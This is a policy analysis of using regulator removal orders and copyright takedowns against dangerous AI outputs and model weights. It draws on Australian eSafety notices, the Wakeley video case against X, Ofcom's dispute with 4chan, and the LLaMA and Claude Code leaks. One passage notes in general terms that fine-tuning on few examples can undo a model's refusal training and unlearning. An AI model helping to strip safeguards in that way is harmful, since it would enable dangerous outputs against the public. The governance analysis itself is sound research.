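# Regulator-ordered takedowns as a model for rapid response to dangerous AI outputs

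## What a removal order is and what it could be aimed at in AI

A removal order is a binding demand by a public authority that a named party take down or block specified material by a deadline. Regulators, police forces and courts use such orders mainly against terrorist propaganda, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. In Australia, where the regulator is the eSafety Commissioner, the law calls the order a removal notice. An order usually covers a single item, such as a video, and sets a deadline of hours or days.

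In AI, authorities could target more than single items of content. A regulator might want to stop a fake nude picture, the online service that produced it, or the underlying model, which may exist as a file on many private computers. Removal orders were designed for single items, so it is unclear whether they can work against all of these targets, or how much of the danger they would remove. Governments are already experimenting in this area. In 2026, a US export-control order concerned Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

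### The six parts of an order

A removal order has six parts: the material, the addressee, the deadline, the territory, the penalty and the review. A hypothetical order against one video could look like this.

> This order requires Kestrel Video Ltd, operator of the Kestrel video site, to block access to video 4417 for all viewers in this country within 24 hours of receiving the order. In the 48-second video, a man assembles a pipe bomb and reads out the quantities, which instructs viewers in violent crime. A court may fine Kestrel up to 500,000 dollars if it does not comply. Kestrel or the person who posted the video may challenge this order before the tribunal within 28 days.

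Orders to remove terrorist content in the European Union follow a standard form, *Removal Order* (2021). It has a field for the exact web address and tick-boxes for the reasons, one of which covers instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The Australian Government's Online Safety Act (2021) is less strict, requiring a notice to identify the material, so far as is reasonably practicable, well enough for the recipient to comply. The same video can appear at many addresses, and an order that names one doesn't cover the others unless the law adds a stay-down duty, which obliges a service to stop users from re-uploading removed material or copies of it.

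A removal order often goes to a company that had no part in making the material. Australian law has a separate notice for each kind of intermediary. A platform or its hosting company can receive a removal notice, a search engine a link deletion notice, and an app store an app removal notice. *Online Content Scheme* (2025), guidance on illegal and restricted material from the regulator, eSafety, says that it can send notices to search engines and app stores only after repeated problems within 12 months and after someone has ignored a removal notice. Internet providers can receive a blocking notice, lasting up to three months at a time, for material that promotes or shows extreme violence.

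Removal orders vary most in their deadlines and territorial scope. The Australian notice allows 24 hours, or longer if the Commissioner agrees, while the European Union gives hosts of terrorist content one hour and requires them to act in all Member States. For other illegal content, Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10)*, limits an order's territory to what is strictly necessary for its purpose. A service can comply with an order that covers only one country by geo-blocking, which means hiding the material only from users there, usually by IP address.

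The Australian penalty for ignoring a removal notice is up to 500 penalty units. At the value that applied until 30 June 2026, this was 156,500 Australian dollars for an individual and up to five times as much for a company. For systematic breaches of the one-hour rule, the Council of the EU's *EU rules to fight terrorist content online* gives a maximum penalty of 4% of turnover. Australian law also requires recipients to comply only to the extent they can, a limit that matters for AI.

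Because review comes after removal, the EU regulation requires the host to preserve removed terrorist content for six months. The host and the uploader can challenge a removal order in court. If the order came from another Member State, they also have 48 hours to ask the authority in the host's home country to examine it. That authority must decide within 72 hours. If it finds that the order breached the regulation or fundamental rights, the host must restore the material immediately.

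### Takedown notices, safety duties and recalls

Services remove plenty of material without an order. eSafety often starts with an informal request because services frequently respond to one faster than to formal action.

Under notice and takedown, a private party notifies a host about material, and the host removes it or risks liability. The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the American version for copyright. A copyright owner sends a notice, and the service removes the material and tells the uploader. If the uploader objects with a counter-notice, the service restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court. No public authority examines the claim before the material is removed. The service is "never obligated to comply", but it does so because complying protects it from paying damages for what its users posted.

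A general safety duty covers how a company runs its service rather than any particular item. eSafety's *Online Safety Designated Internet Services Class 1A Class 1B Industry Standard 2024* (2024) is meant to make providers set up systems to manage the risk that Australians will generate, distribute or see seriously harmful material through their services. The word "generate" matters for services that make pictures on request. Removal orders can also lead to broader duties. In the EU, an authority can declare a host exposed to terrorist content after two final removal orders within 12 months, and the host must then take protective measures of its choice.

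A recall takes a whole model or product out of use. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recalling an AI system under the EU's AI Act as getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, a provision of the Act reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These terms suit physical goods better than files, because someone who returns a file can keep a copy.

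### How models circulate

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers that determines how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review commissioned by governments, describes a range of ways companies give access to their models. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through an app, a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests. With an open-weight model, the public can download the weights.

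Publishing weights takes little more than uploading a file. On Hugging Face, a large host (a site where users upload and download models), the developer creates a page for the model, uploads the weights, adds a description and makes the page public. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* also describes a gate that lets the developer limit access to people who meet stated conditions. Users who have downloaded the model can change it and run it without further contact with the host or the developer.

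One way to change a model is to train it further on new data, which produces a fine-tune. The extra training shifts the model's numbers and produces a new file about as large as the original. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. It can also undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. To make this harder, developers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed such unlearning. The report also says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

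An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small add-on file that changes what a base model does without altering the base model's own file. A model stores its weights in large grids, and a grid of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA can store a simplified version of the change to that grid as two thin grids that are multiplied together. If these are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original. The adapter's small size makes it quick to share, but it works only with the base model.

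A compressed copy stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it can run on ordinary computers. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but its file is different, so software that searches for exact duplicates will miss it.

People who make these variants can upload them to the same host or another one, under any name. Hugging Face advises developers to give each variant its own page and address, so an order naming one address reaches only one variant. The site can show which models descend from which, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how uploaders declare the base model of a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed copy or a merge of several models. An uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the base model undeclared.

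### What an order could name

An authority could aim a removal order at any of six kinds of AI object. The table lists who can act on each and what their action would achieve.

| Object | Who can remove it or switch it off | Who can make it harder to reach | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generated image or text | The user who posted it; the platform; the platform's hosting company | Search engine; internet provider | Ends viewing on that service. Saved copies remain, and the model can make another |
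| A hosted model or one of its features | The model provider; the company whose servers it rents | App store; search engine; internet provider | Stops new output from that service. Earlier output remains |
| A file of weights | The user or developer who uploaded it; the model host | Search engine; internet provider | Stops new downloads from that page. Downloaded copies still work |
| A fine-tune | The user who uploaded it; the model host | Search engine; internet provider | Stops new downloads of the variant. Others can repeat the training on the original model |
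| An adapter | The user who uploaded it; the model host | Search engine; internet provider | Stops new downloads of the add-on. The base model remains, and saved adapters still work with it |
| A compressed copy | The user who uploaded it; the model host | Search engine; internet provider | Stops new downloads of that version. The original and other compressed versions remain |

How much a removal order helps depends on the kind of harm. A fake nude picture injures the person in it for as long as others can look at it, so taking it down ends part of the injury even if some viewers have saved it. With instructions for a weapon, one capable reader is enough to cause the harm, and removal does nothing about the people who have already read them.

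Of the possible targets, a single company has the most control over a hosted model. The provider can switch off one feature, such as photo editing, or the whole model, and the change applies to every user of the service. Switching off the whole model also cuts off lawful users and any business that built its product on the API. A company that runs an open-weight model or somebody's fine-tune on its own servers has the same control, but only over its own service.

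Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of published weights. They still see some value in removal by a host, since it puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can look for a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. An order against weights therefore makes the file harder to get for people who do not yet have it. The original developer can stop offering the model, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

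Existing law fits some of these objects better than others. The Australian regulator decides whether material is illegal by asking how the national classification board would rate it, and assesses anything other than a film, publication or computer game as if it were a film. This test works for a generated video but is hard to apply to a file of model weights, which shows nothing until someone runs it and then produces output that depends on the request. The app removal notice comes closer to fitting a model, because it covers programs that help people post or share illegal material, but the regulator can send it only to an app store.

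### Five tests

Orders against such different objects can be compared using five tests. Speed is how long the material stayed available after the order. The time between first publication and the order also counts, because copies spread during it. Completeness is the share of copies removed, both on the addressee's service and elsewhere. Reach across borders covers whether people abroad also lost access and how easily people at home could get around a geo-block. Errors include lawful material that disappeared, lawful uses that stopped, and orders that a court or tribunal later overturned. The fifth test is what came back, as a new upload, on another site or as a close substitute.

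How much each test matters depends on what the order targets. Taking down a fast-spreading video for even two days may prevent most of the viewing. A model file stays useful for much longer, so taking it down achieves little if a copy appears on another host two days later.

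## Australia's removal notices and the Wakeley stabbing video

Australia's eSafety Commissioner was the first government agency to run a dedicated scheme for removing intimate images posted without consent, according to *Regulating image-based abuse* (Burton, Minihan and Nicholas, 2025), the agency's study of the scheme's first five years. The agency now has powers over several other kinds of material, and it has published counts of how often it uses these powers. It mostly requests removal, and services usually agree. Its one large public fight over an order was with the social media company X, about an 11-second video of a stabbing in a Sydney church.

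### From complaint to notice

A removal notice usually starts with a complaint to eSafety. The Online Safety Act has four complaint schemes, each with its own test for the material.

Under the child cyberbullying scheme, the material must target a particular Australian child and be likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate them. The test for adult cyber-abuse is stricter. The material must be menacing, harassing or offensive, and an ordinary reasonable person must conclude that its author probably intended serious harm to a particular Australian adult. Image-based abuse means sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image without the consent of the person in it. Deepfakes count, and eSafety doesn't have to find that anyone meant harm. The fourth scheme covers illegal and restricted content. Its most serious category, class 1, includes material that the national classification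 board has refused to classify or would probably refuse, such as child sexual abuse material and footage of extreme violence.

Victims of cyberbullying and adult cyber-abuse must complain to the service and give it 48 hours before eSafety can order removal. eSafety can order the removal of intimate images and class 1 material without a waiting period.

In the three abuse schemes, eSafety can send a notice to the person who posted the material as well as to the service or its hosting company. Four notices that eSafety sent to Meta and X in September 2025 follow a standard form. Each specified the posts in an attachment and gave the company the usual 24 hours to comply. eSafety warned that a court could fine the company up to 825,000 Australian dollars for missing the deadline and up to the same amount for each further day. The company could seek an internal review within 30 days or go to the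 Administrative Review Tribunal within 28, and the tribunal could replace eSafety's decision with its own. The company still had to comply during a review unless eSafety or the tribunal told it otherwise.

If a recipient does not cooperate, eSafety can issue a formal warning or ask the Federal Court for a fine or an injunction. It can also give someone who has shared intimate images a remedial direction, which is an order to take steps to prevent it from happening again. Link deletion and app removal notices are a last resort for class 1 material.

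### How often eSafety uses its powers

In response to a freedom of information request, eSafety released counts for each power in the Act from 2021–22 to 31 December 2025. The table gives the main ones. An informal notification alerts a service to material without ordering it to act.

| Scheme | Complaints received | Removal notices | Informal notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child cyberbullying | 11,573 | 3 | 2,618 |
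| Image-based abuse | 32,133 | 22 | 10,237 |
| Adult cyber-abuse | 14,370 | 22 | 1,423 |
| Illegal or restricted content | 66,833 | 74 | 3,590 |

Across the four schemes, eSafety sent 121 removal notices and 17,868 informal notifications, or about 148 for every notice. Of the 22 notices about intimate images, 12 went to hosting companies, eight to online services and two to the people who had posted the images. eSafety also issued 14 remedial directions under that scheme. Formal notices about illegal content became more common late in the period, with 34 of the 74 sent in the last six months of 2025.

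eSafety has rarely used its powers over search engines and app stores. It issued 15 link deletion notices and no app removal notices in the whole period, so there is no practical experience with app removal notices, the type that comes closest to fitting an AI model.

Even a formal notice does not always get content removed by its deadline. Between 1 January and 17 May 2025, eSafety issued two notices about illegal content, on 12 and 25 March. Both went to overseas hosting companies and concerned child sexual abuse material. eSafety logged both as "Not complied with, but content subsequently removed", so whether they worked depends on whether success means removal or compliance. The log gives neither a date nor a reason for the removal. The host may have acted late, or its customer may have deleted the files.

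eSafety's best-known figure counts material that came down. In June 2025 eSafety (2025) put its success rate at "up to 98 per cent in cases of image-based abuse". By July 2026 the "up to" had gone. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, spoke of removal powers and a 98 per cent success rate, as reported by Rintoul, in *Big tech failing to detect sextortion with Australian cases continuing to rise*. The rate applies to intimate images and not to violent videos or other illegal material. eSafety quotes it as a bare percentage, so it is unclear how many requests lie behind it, how quickly the images had to go, or whether a case counts as a success when some copies remain.

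The regulator issued only 22 notices in about four years, so orders can account directly for very little of that success. They may still help indirectly, because services know that refusing a request can lead to an order and a fine.

Burton and colleagues give a fuller count for 2018 to 2023, when eSafety sent 1,961 removal requests. Services removed all or some of the material in 89.9% of cases, so this figure counts partial removals as successes. Reports to the scheme rose from 849 in 2018–19 to 9,060 in 2022–23, with the growth led by sexual extortion and child sexual exploitation.

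The study's requests and the table's informal notifications must be different units, because eSafety logged 8,025 such notifications for image-based abuse in 2021–22 and 2022–23 alone. Either success rate therefore may not apply to the 10,237 notifications. Both rates also concern material that most large services already ban under their own rules. Hosts might well be less willing to remove an AI model they consider useful and lawful.

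### Requests that go further than orders

An informal request is quick partly because, unlike an order, it doesn't come with formal reasons or review rights. Without these checks, a regulator can more easily ask for more than it could legally demand.

The adult cyber-abuse figures suggest that eSafety did so. Of 13,585 valid complaints, only 640 met the Act's threshold, yet eSafety sent 1,423 informal notifications. One complaint can lead to several notifications, but the gap is so large that many probably concerned material eSafety could not have ordered removed.

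One such alert, about a post by a Ms Baumgarten objecting to what she saw as gender activism in schools, led to a political dispute. Opposition senator Sarah Henderson alleged in a press release, *Albanese Government must investigate misuse of eSafety Commissioner's powers*, that eSafety had acted outside its powers and had targeted the post because of its opinions. At a Senate hearing, Inman Grant denied that the post was targeted for its opinions. eSafety has since reworded its alerts to make clear that platforms do not have to act.

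eSafety has also renamed its informal requests "complaint notifications" to avoid the impression that they direct platforms to act, according to its *FOI 25278 Document created under section 17 of the FOI Act*. The same document contains figures relevant to the fear that officials use the scheme to silence critics. Up to mid-2025, 80 of the 1,418 notifications about adult cyber-abuse followed complaints from people with government email addresses, and the rest came from the general public.

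The number of informal notifications eSafety sent about adult cyber-abuse then fell from 219 in 2024–25 to five in the second half of 2025. In those six months it sent 57 service provider notifications, which the Act provides for, compared with 44 in the whole of the previous year.

### The Wakeley video

On the evening of 15 April 2024, an attacker repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, Sydney. A short video of the attack soon appeared on social media. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), eSafety emailed X on the day of the attack, and a company representative replied that X's teams were aware of the situation and that eSafety should use the legal requests form. On 16 April eSafety sent an informal request through the form. It received no further response and issued a removal notice the same day.

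The notice listed the web addresses of 65 posts on X and required the company to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the video. Some of the other large platforms that eSafety had approached removed the video entirely. X agreed only to geo-block the 65 posts in Australia.

eSafety did not accept this as compliance, because a significant number of Australians use a virtual private network, or VPN. A VPN routes a person's connection through a server somewhere else, often in another country, and the website sees the server's IP address instead of the user's own. Someone in Sydney with a VPN could therefore still watch the video on X.

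The Commissioner asked the Federal Court for a fine and an injunction. She proposed several versions of the injunction, all of which would have applied worldwide. They would have required X to delete the posts, hide them from everyone but their authors, cover them with a notice that users could not dismiss, or keep them out of search results and feeds.

On 22 April Justice Geoffrey Kennett granted a temporary injunction that gave X 24 hours to cover the posts with a notice. X's lawyer had only just received the papers and had no formal instructions. Two days later the court extended the injunction to 10 May, and eSafety's *Media statement* (2024) described it as requiring X to hide the material immediately. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused to remove the videos worldwide. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called him an "arrogant billionaire who thinks he's above the law", quoted in SBS's *Elon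 Musk's X will no longer be forced to remove videos*. On 13 May, after hearing both sides, Kennett declined to extend the injunction.

### Why the court refused worldwide removal

Kennett first had to decide what "removal" means. The Act treats material as removed when it is "neither accessible to, nor delivered to, any of the end-users in Australia". He read "in Australia" in its ordinary geographical sense, which includes a person in Sydney whose VPN gives them a foreign IP address. eSafety was therefore right that geo-blocking alone did not count as removal under the Act.

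However, a notice can require only reasonable steps towards removal. Kennett had no doubt that X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts, since other platforms had done so and no US law prevented it. But the question was whether Australian law could reasonably require X to delete them, and he thought there was a powerful argument that it could not.

His main reason was the comity of nations, the respect countries owe each other's authority over their own affairs. Australian courts presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate matters that properly belong to another country unless it clearly says so. A worldwide order would have let the Commissioner decide what an American company could show social media users throughout the world, including people with no connection to Australia. The Act does apply to conduct outside Australia, which Kennett took to mean that X could breach a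 notice by failing to act abroad. But he found no clear sign that Parliament had wanted notices to have a worldwide effect.

The judge also doubted that the injunction would achieve much. Expert witnesses on US law agreed that an American court would not enforce it, and courts are reluctant to make orders that nobody can enforce. The video was still available on other platforms, though harder to find there. Hiding it on X would have reduced casual viewing without stopping anyone determined to see it.

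X also objected that the video was not class 1 material. eSafety's officer had noted that the state premier and the police had described the attack as terrorism, but that arguably has no bearing on how the classification board would rate a video of it. Kennett thought it arguable that the video was too short and not detailed enough for the board to refuse it classification. He left that question to the tribunal that reviews such decisions and treated the notice as valid for the time being.

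He also banned publication of the 65 addresses, because the list would have shown people with a VPN where to find the video. An authority that orders the removal of a dangerous AI model would face the same problem if it published the order.

The ruling settled only the temporary injunction. The full arguments were due at a trial in July, as Wilding noted at the time in *Bishop video*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. The Commissioner discontinued the court case before then, on 5 June, according to Mi3's *eSafety Commissioner drops case against X Corp over violent content* (2024). eSafety said she had weighed several considerations, including the number of cases the agency was fighting, and would defend the notice before the tribunal instead. The court case therefore ended without a final judgment on how far a removal notice can reach.

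### For and against worldwide orders

eSafety's case for worldwide removal rested on the purpose of the Act, which is to protect Australians, including those who use VPNs. Neither side disputed that worldwide removal was the only way to keep all of them from reaching the posts. The Commissioner also wanted to stop the footage from going viral and inciting further violence, as Mi3 reported, and violence can spread from viewers abroad. Kennett himself accepted that the terrorism label might make the video more useful for recruitment or intimidation. The burden on X would have been light, too, since it already had a way of covering posts with a notice.

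The objection is that any other government could claim the same power. Kennett described widespread alarm that one country's official could restrict what people all over the world see, and noted that some regimes would use such a power for purposes far from benign. If every country's orders applied everywhere, users could see only material that no government had banned. People abroad would also lose access to lawful material because of a decision by an official who does not answer to them.

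For a violent video, the objection seems stronger than the regulator's argument, because geo-blocking stops most local viewing and each VPN user who gets around it adds one more viewer. The regulator's argument is stronger for model weights. One person who downloads the file through a VPN can pass it on to others who don't have one, so the same gap in a geo-block lets through much more of the harm. The legal difficulty is no smaller, though, because the order would still govern what a foreign company offers to people in other countries.

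### Geo-blocking since 2024

The Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* interprets the judgment as holding that geo-blocking is a reasonable step under a removal notice. eSafety now goes further, stating in each of its September 2025 notices to Meta and X that it would accept geo-blocking in Australia as "substantive compliance". In practice, the regulator has stopped insisting on the point about VPNs, although Kennett had agreed with its reading of the Act.

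eSafety also strengthened its position on classification. In 2024 its officer had relied on her own view of what the classification board would decide about the Wakeley video. In each of the 2025 notices, eSafety could point to at least one clip that the board had actually refused to classify. The clips it submitted could be very short (two of them ran for 5 and 19 seconds), and it paid 970 dollars for each priority application.

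In three of the notices, eSafety then treated other clips as class 1 because they were "substantially similar" to a clip the board had refused. The board had classified two of the 42 items in one notice to Meta, and four of the 22 in a notice to X. This shortcut could be useful against AI models, which tend to circulate in many slightly different versions. But it would be harder to apply, because people can compare two clips by watching them for a few seconds, while nobody can tell whether two models behave alike by looking at their weights. eSafety also still had to specify every item.

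### Resistance in the United States

Most large platforms are American, so regulators elsewhere often depend on an American company's willingness to obey. The anonymous message board 4chan refused outright when Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, demanded that it hand over information, assess the risk of illegal content and check users' ages. These demands were not removal orders, but enforcing them poses the same problem.

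Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not supplying information, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 it added £520,000, most of it for the lack of age checks, according to Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026). On 27 August 2025, 4chan and the company behind another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already asked a federal court in Washington to declare in effect that the British law was unenforceable against them. They mainly argued that enforcing the law against American companies is unconstitutional, according to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025).

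Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. Foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in the United States, and he rejected the forums' argument that Ofcom fell under an exception for commercial activity. He said the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Curcio notes that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines.

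The judge's comments on collection gave Ofcom little encouragement. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes him as saying that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not have to enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and campaigns against foreign regulators, but the quotations suggest that Ofcom won the case without getting any closer to collecting the money.

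Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October 2026 that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the fines. According to a report by the political blog Guido Fawkes, reproduced in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), she also said that day that companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had geo-blocked the UK, and three were still running unchanged.

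These figures describe companies that Ofcom had already fined, but many others comply before being fined. Ofcom sent 197 demands for information to businesses with US addresses, and almost all of them quietly complied, according to the office of Rep. Davidson, a Republican sponsoring a bill against such demands. Byrne counts only four refusals, all by his own clients. Both men want to show how far foreign regulators reach into the United States, so they have reason to stress how many companies obey. Still, their account fits the Australian pattern, in which large companies usually cooperate and a few refuse. The sites that refuse may well be the ones where users are most likely to post the worst material.

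American politicians are now trying to make refusal easier. The best-known proposal, the GRANITE Act, grew out of the 4chan litigation. Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* explains that its supporters saw a gap in the law because foreign regulators could impose large fines on American websites while remaining immune from suit. Wyoming's version would have let residents sue foreign governments over censorship, with remedies including statutory damages of $1 million per violation. Byrne, who helped draft the bill, reports in *The Diet GRANITE Act* (2026) that the state's House of Representatives passed it by 46 votes to 12. It went no further in 2026, and he plans another attempt in 2027, possibly with a milder text that drops the right to sue. West Virginia senators introduced their own version in February (West Virginia Legislature, *Senate Bill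 923*, 2026).

Federal law governs the immunity of foreign governments, so a state law can do little about it. *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, from R Street, a think tank that supports the idea, therefore argues that Congress should take up the issue. In October 2026 a federal GRANITE Act was before both chambers. According to the trade group NetChoice, it would stop American courts from enforcing foreign orders and fines based on what it defines as censorship laws, and it would let the targets ask a federal court to declare those orders and fines unenforceable. It would also remove the immunity of foreign states that try to collect. The bill builds on the SPEECH Act of 2010, which took a similar approach to foreign defamation judgments and passed Congress unanimously.

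In February 2026 prominent Republicans were considering the more drastic step of banning American platforms from applying EU content rules to American users, as well as visa bans for EU officials, according to Brussels Signal's *US mulls visa bans and stripping immunity from EU officials enforcing censorship* (2026). Under such a ban, even a platform that wanted to cooperate could still geo-block material in Europe but could no longer agree to remove it worldwide, which several platforms did voluntarily with the Wakeley video.

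The US government has also acted against individuals. Imran Ahmed, who runs the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, sued to stop the Trump administration from detaining and deporting him over his work on online safety. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2026, according to the group's *We will not be silenced* (2026).

### From single notices to wider duties

In July 2026, X accused Australia of undermining US law by planning tougher enforcement of its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk’s X Says Australia Social Media Ban Crackdown Undermines International Law* (2026). In November, Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap warned that a new online safety bill would lead to censorship. The Commissioner rejected the warning, according to Stan's *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (2026). The bill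 would create a "digital duty of care", making companies legally responsible for keeping their platforms safe instead of waiting for a regulator to point out individual posts.

eSafety already enforces some duties of this broader kind, including codes and standards that reach AI services and model hosts. In July 2026 it took the messaging platform Telegram to court under its standard for messaging services, as described in AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026). The maximum penalty is 54.6 million dollars, about 66 times the maximum for missing the deadline on a removal notice. eSafety alleges that Telegram failed to detect and remove terrorist material that was already well known, including the livestream of the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch.

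## Copyright notice and takedown, from web links to model weights

Australia's regulator sent 121 removal notices in about four years, while Google's search engine received 345 million copyright takedown requests in 2014 alone. *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, a research summary from Copyright Evidence, gives the Google figure and puts the 2009 total at fewer than 100. Private copyright owners and their agents send these requests under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. AI companies have used the same law to try to contain leaks of model weights in 2023 and of a coding tool's source code in 2026.

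### How section 512 works

A website that stores its users' files can be liable when one of those files infringes copyright, and American courts can award up to 150,000 dollars per work if the infringement is wilful. Under the safe harbour in Section 512 of the copyright statute, the host owes no damages for its users' uploads if it meets certain conditions. It must name an agent to receive complaints, not profit directly from infringement it could control, and act once it knows about infringing material. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies. The host does not have to monitor its service for infringement.

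According to the U.S. Code's *Limitations on liability relating to material online*, a notice needs a signature, contact details, the name of the copyrighted work, and enough information for the host to find the material. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and confirm that the notice is accurate. The penalty for perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be acting for the owner, so being wrong about the infringement is not perjury.

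After a valid notice, the host must remove the material "expeditiously", but the statute doesn't specify a number of hours. An uploader who objects can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake. They must also give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The US Copyright Office notes that this requirement to accept jurisdiction applies to people living abroad too. Because the host waits 10 to 14 business days before restoring the material, a lawful file can stay offline for at least two weeks even if the uploader objects immediately.

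Hosts must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute does not set the number of infringements that should lead to closure.

The penalty for false notices is weak. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages and legal costs, but "knowingly" is hard to prove. *Lenz v. Universal Music* concerned a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that senders must consider fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying, before sending a notice. But it also held that a sincere belief that the material infringes protects the sender, even if that belief is mistaken.

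### Why it needs no regulator

Section 512 divides the work among parties that each have a reason to do it. Copyright owners look for copies because copies cost them money. The host, which wants to keep its safe harbour, checks little more than whether the notice is complete. An uploader who wants the material restored has to object, and a judge becomes involved only if the owner then sues. Most cases end before that, so the government spends almost nothing on them.

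Copyright takedown takes little effort to run because copyright owners have a private motive to look for infringing copies. The person most at risk from a model that helps make a weapon is an unknown future victim, who has no copyright to assert and no reason yet to look for the file.

### How often notices are wrong

The best-known evidence on errors is now a decade old. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) drew on interviews and surveys of online services and copyright owners, and on two samples of notices. For the first sample, the researchers randomly selected just over 1,800 requests from the more than 108 million that Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, had received over six months. Automated systems had sent almost all of the sampled requests to Google's web search. The researchers compared the work named in each request with the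 material it targeted.

In 4.2% of these requests, the targeted material clearly was not the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, about 4.5 million requests in the full set would have been mistaken. The researchers also found that 28.4% of requests raised clear questions about their validity, for example because they identified the material poorly or fair use might have applied.

The second sample covered Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent many of the notices. About 70% of the notices in the sample raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of them, but even without that person's notices, over a third of the rest raised serious questions.

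A critique on a University of Akron blog argues that these notices are "not nearly so questionable" as the study suggests, and that the study's policy proposals would hurt copyright owners of every size. The objection is partly persuasive, because a notice can be badly drafted or open to a fair-use defence and still target a real infringement. The 4.2% figure is firmer because it counts requests that targeted the wrong thing.

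The notices in the two samples also had different flaws. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* explains that the problems with automated notices were mostly in identifying works, while those with smaller owners' notices were mostly in the underlying legal claim. Both problems could arise with AI models. Software that searches for variants of a banned model might match the wrong files, and a person angry about a model might complain without legal grounds.

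Hosts do little to correct either type of error. Services told Urban and colleagues that they sometimes removed doubtful material because they feared liability, and that they rarely received counter-notices. A scheme can therefore look accurate because few people object, even if many have good reason to.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model that it gave only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan. CyberScoop reported soon afterwards that the model was easy to get through various torrents, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A torrent passes a file between its users' computers, so there is no single host to notify. Meta stood by its policy of limited release.

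Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) is dated 20 March, 17 days after the 4chan post. OpSec Online sent it to GitHub on Meta's behalf. It listed LLaMA as the copyrighted work and a single repository (a project's folder of files), llama-dl, as the place of infringement. That repository contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, but not the weights themselves.

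The agent added a sentence claiming that, based on "the representative number of forks" reviewed, all or most of the forks were infringing too. A fork is a user's copy of a repository, which GitHub records as linked to the original. When a repository and its forks total more than 100 repositories and the sender makes this claim, GitHub applies the notice to all of them. In this case it acted against 403 repositories.

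The notice therefore removed a convenient way to download the model from one site, but the torrents kept working. On 6 June, a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns about spam, fraud and malware and asked how the company was responding to the model's "unrestrained availability".

The procedure worked against LLaMA partly because GitHub did not have to decide whether Meta owned any copyright in the weights. American law protects only works with a human author, and an automated training process sets the numbers in a weights file, so it is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in them. The sender of a takedown notice can avoid that question as long as nobody sends a counter-notice.

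### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The code was for the program that customers run on their own computers and did not include the weights of the model the program connects to. It was in a 59.8-megabyte file shipped with version 2.1.88, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Anthropic deleted that version, but users had already begun copying the code to GitHub.

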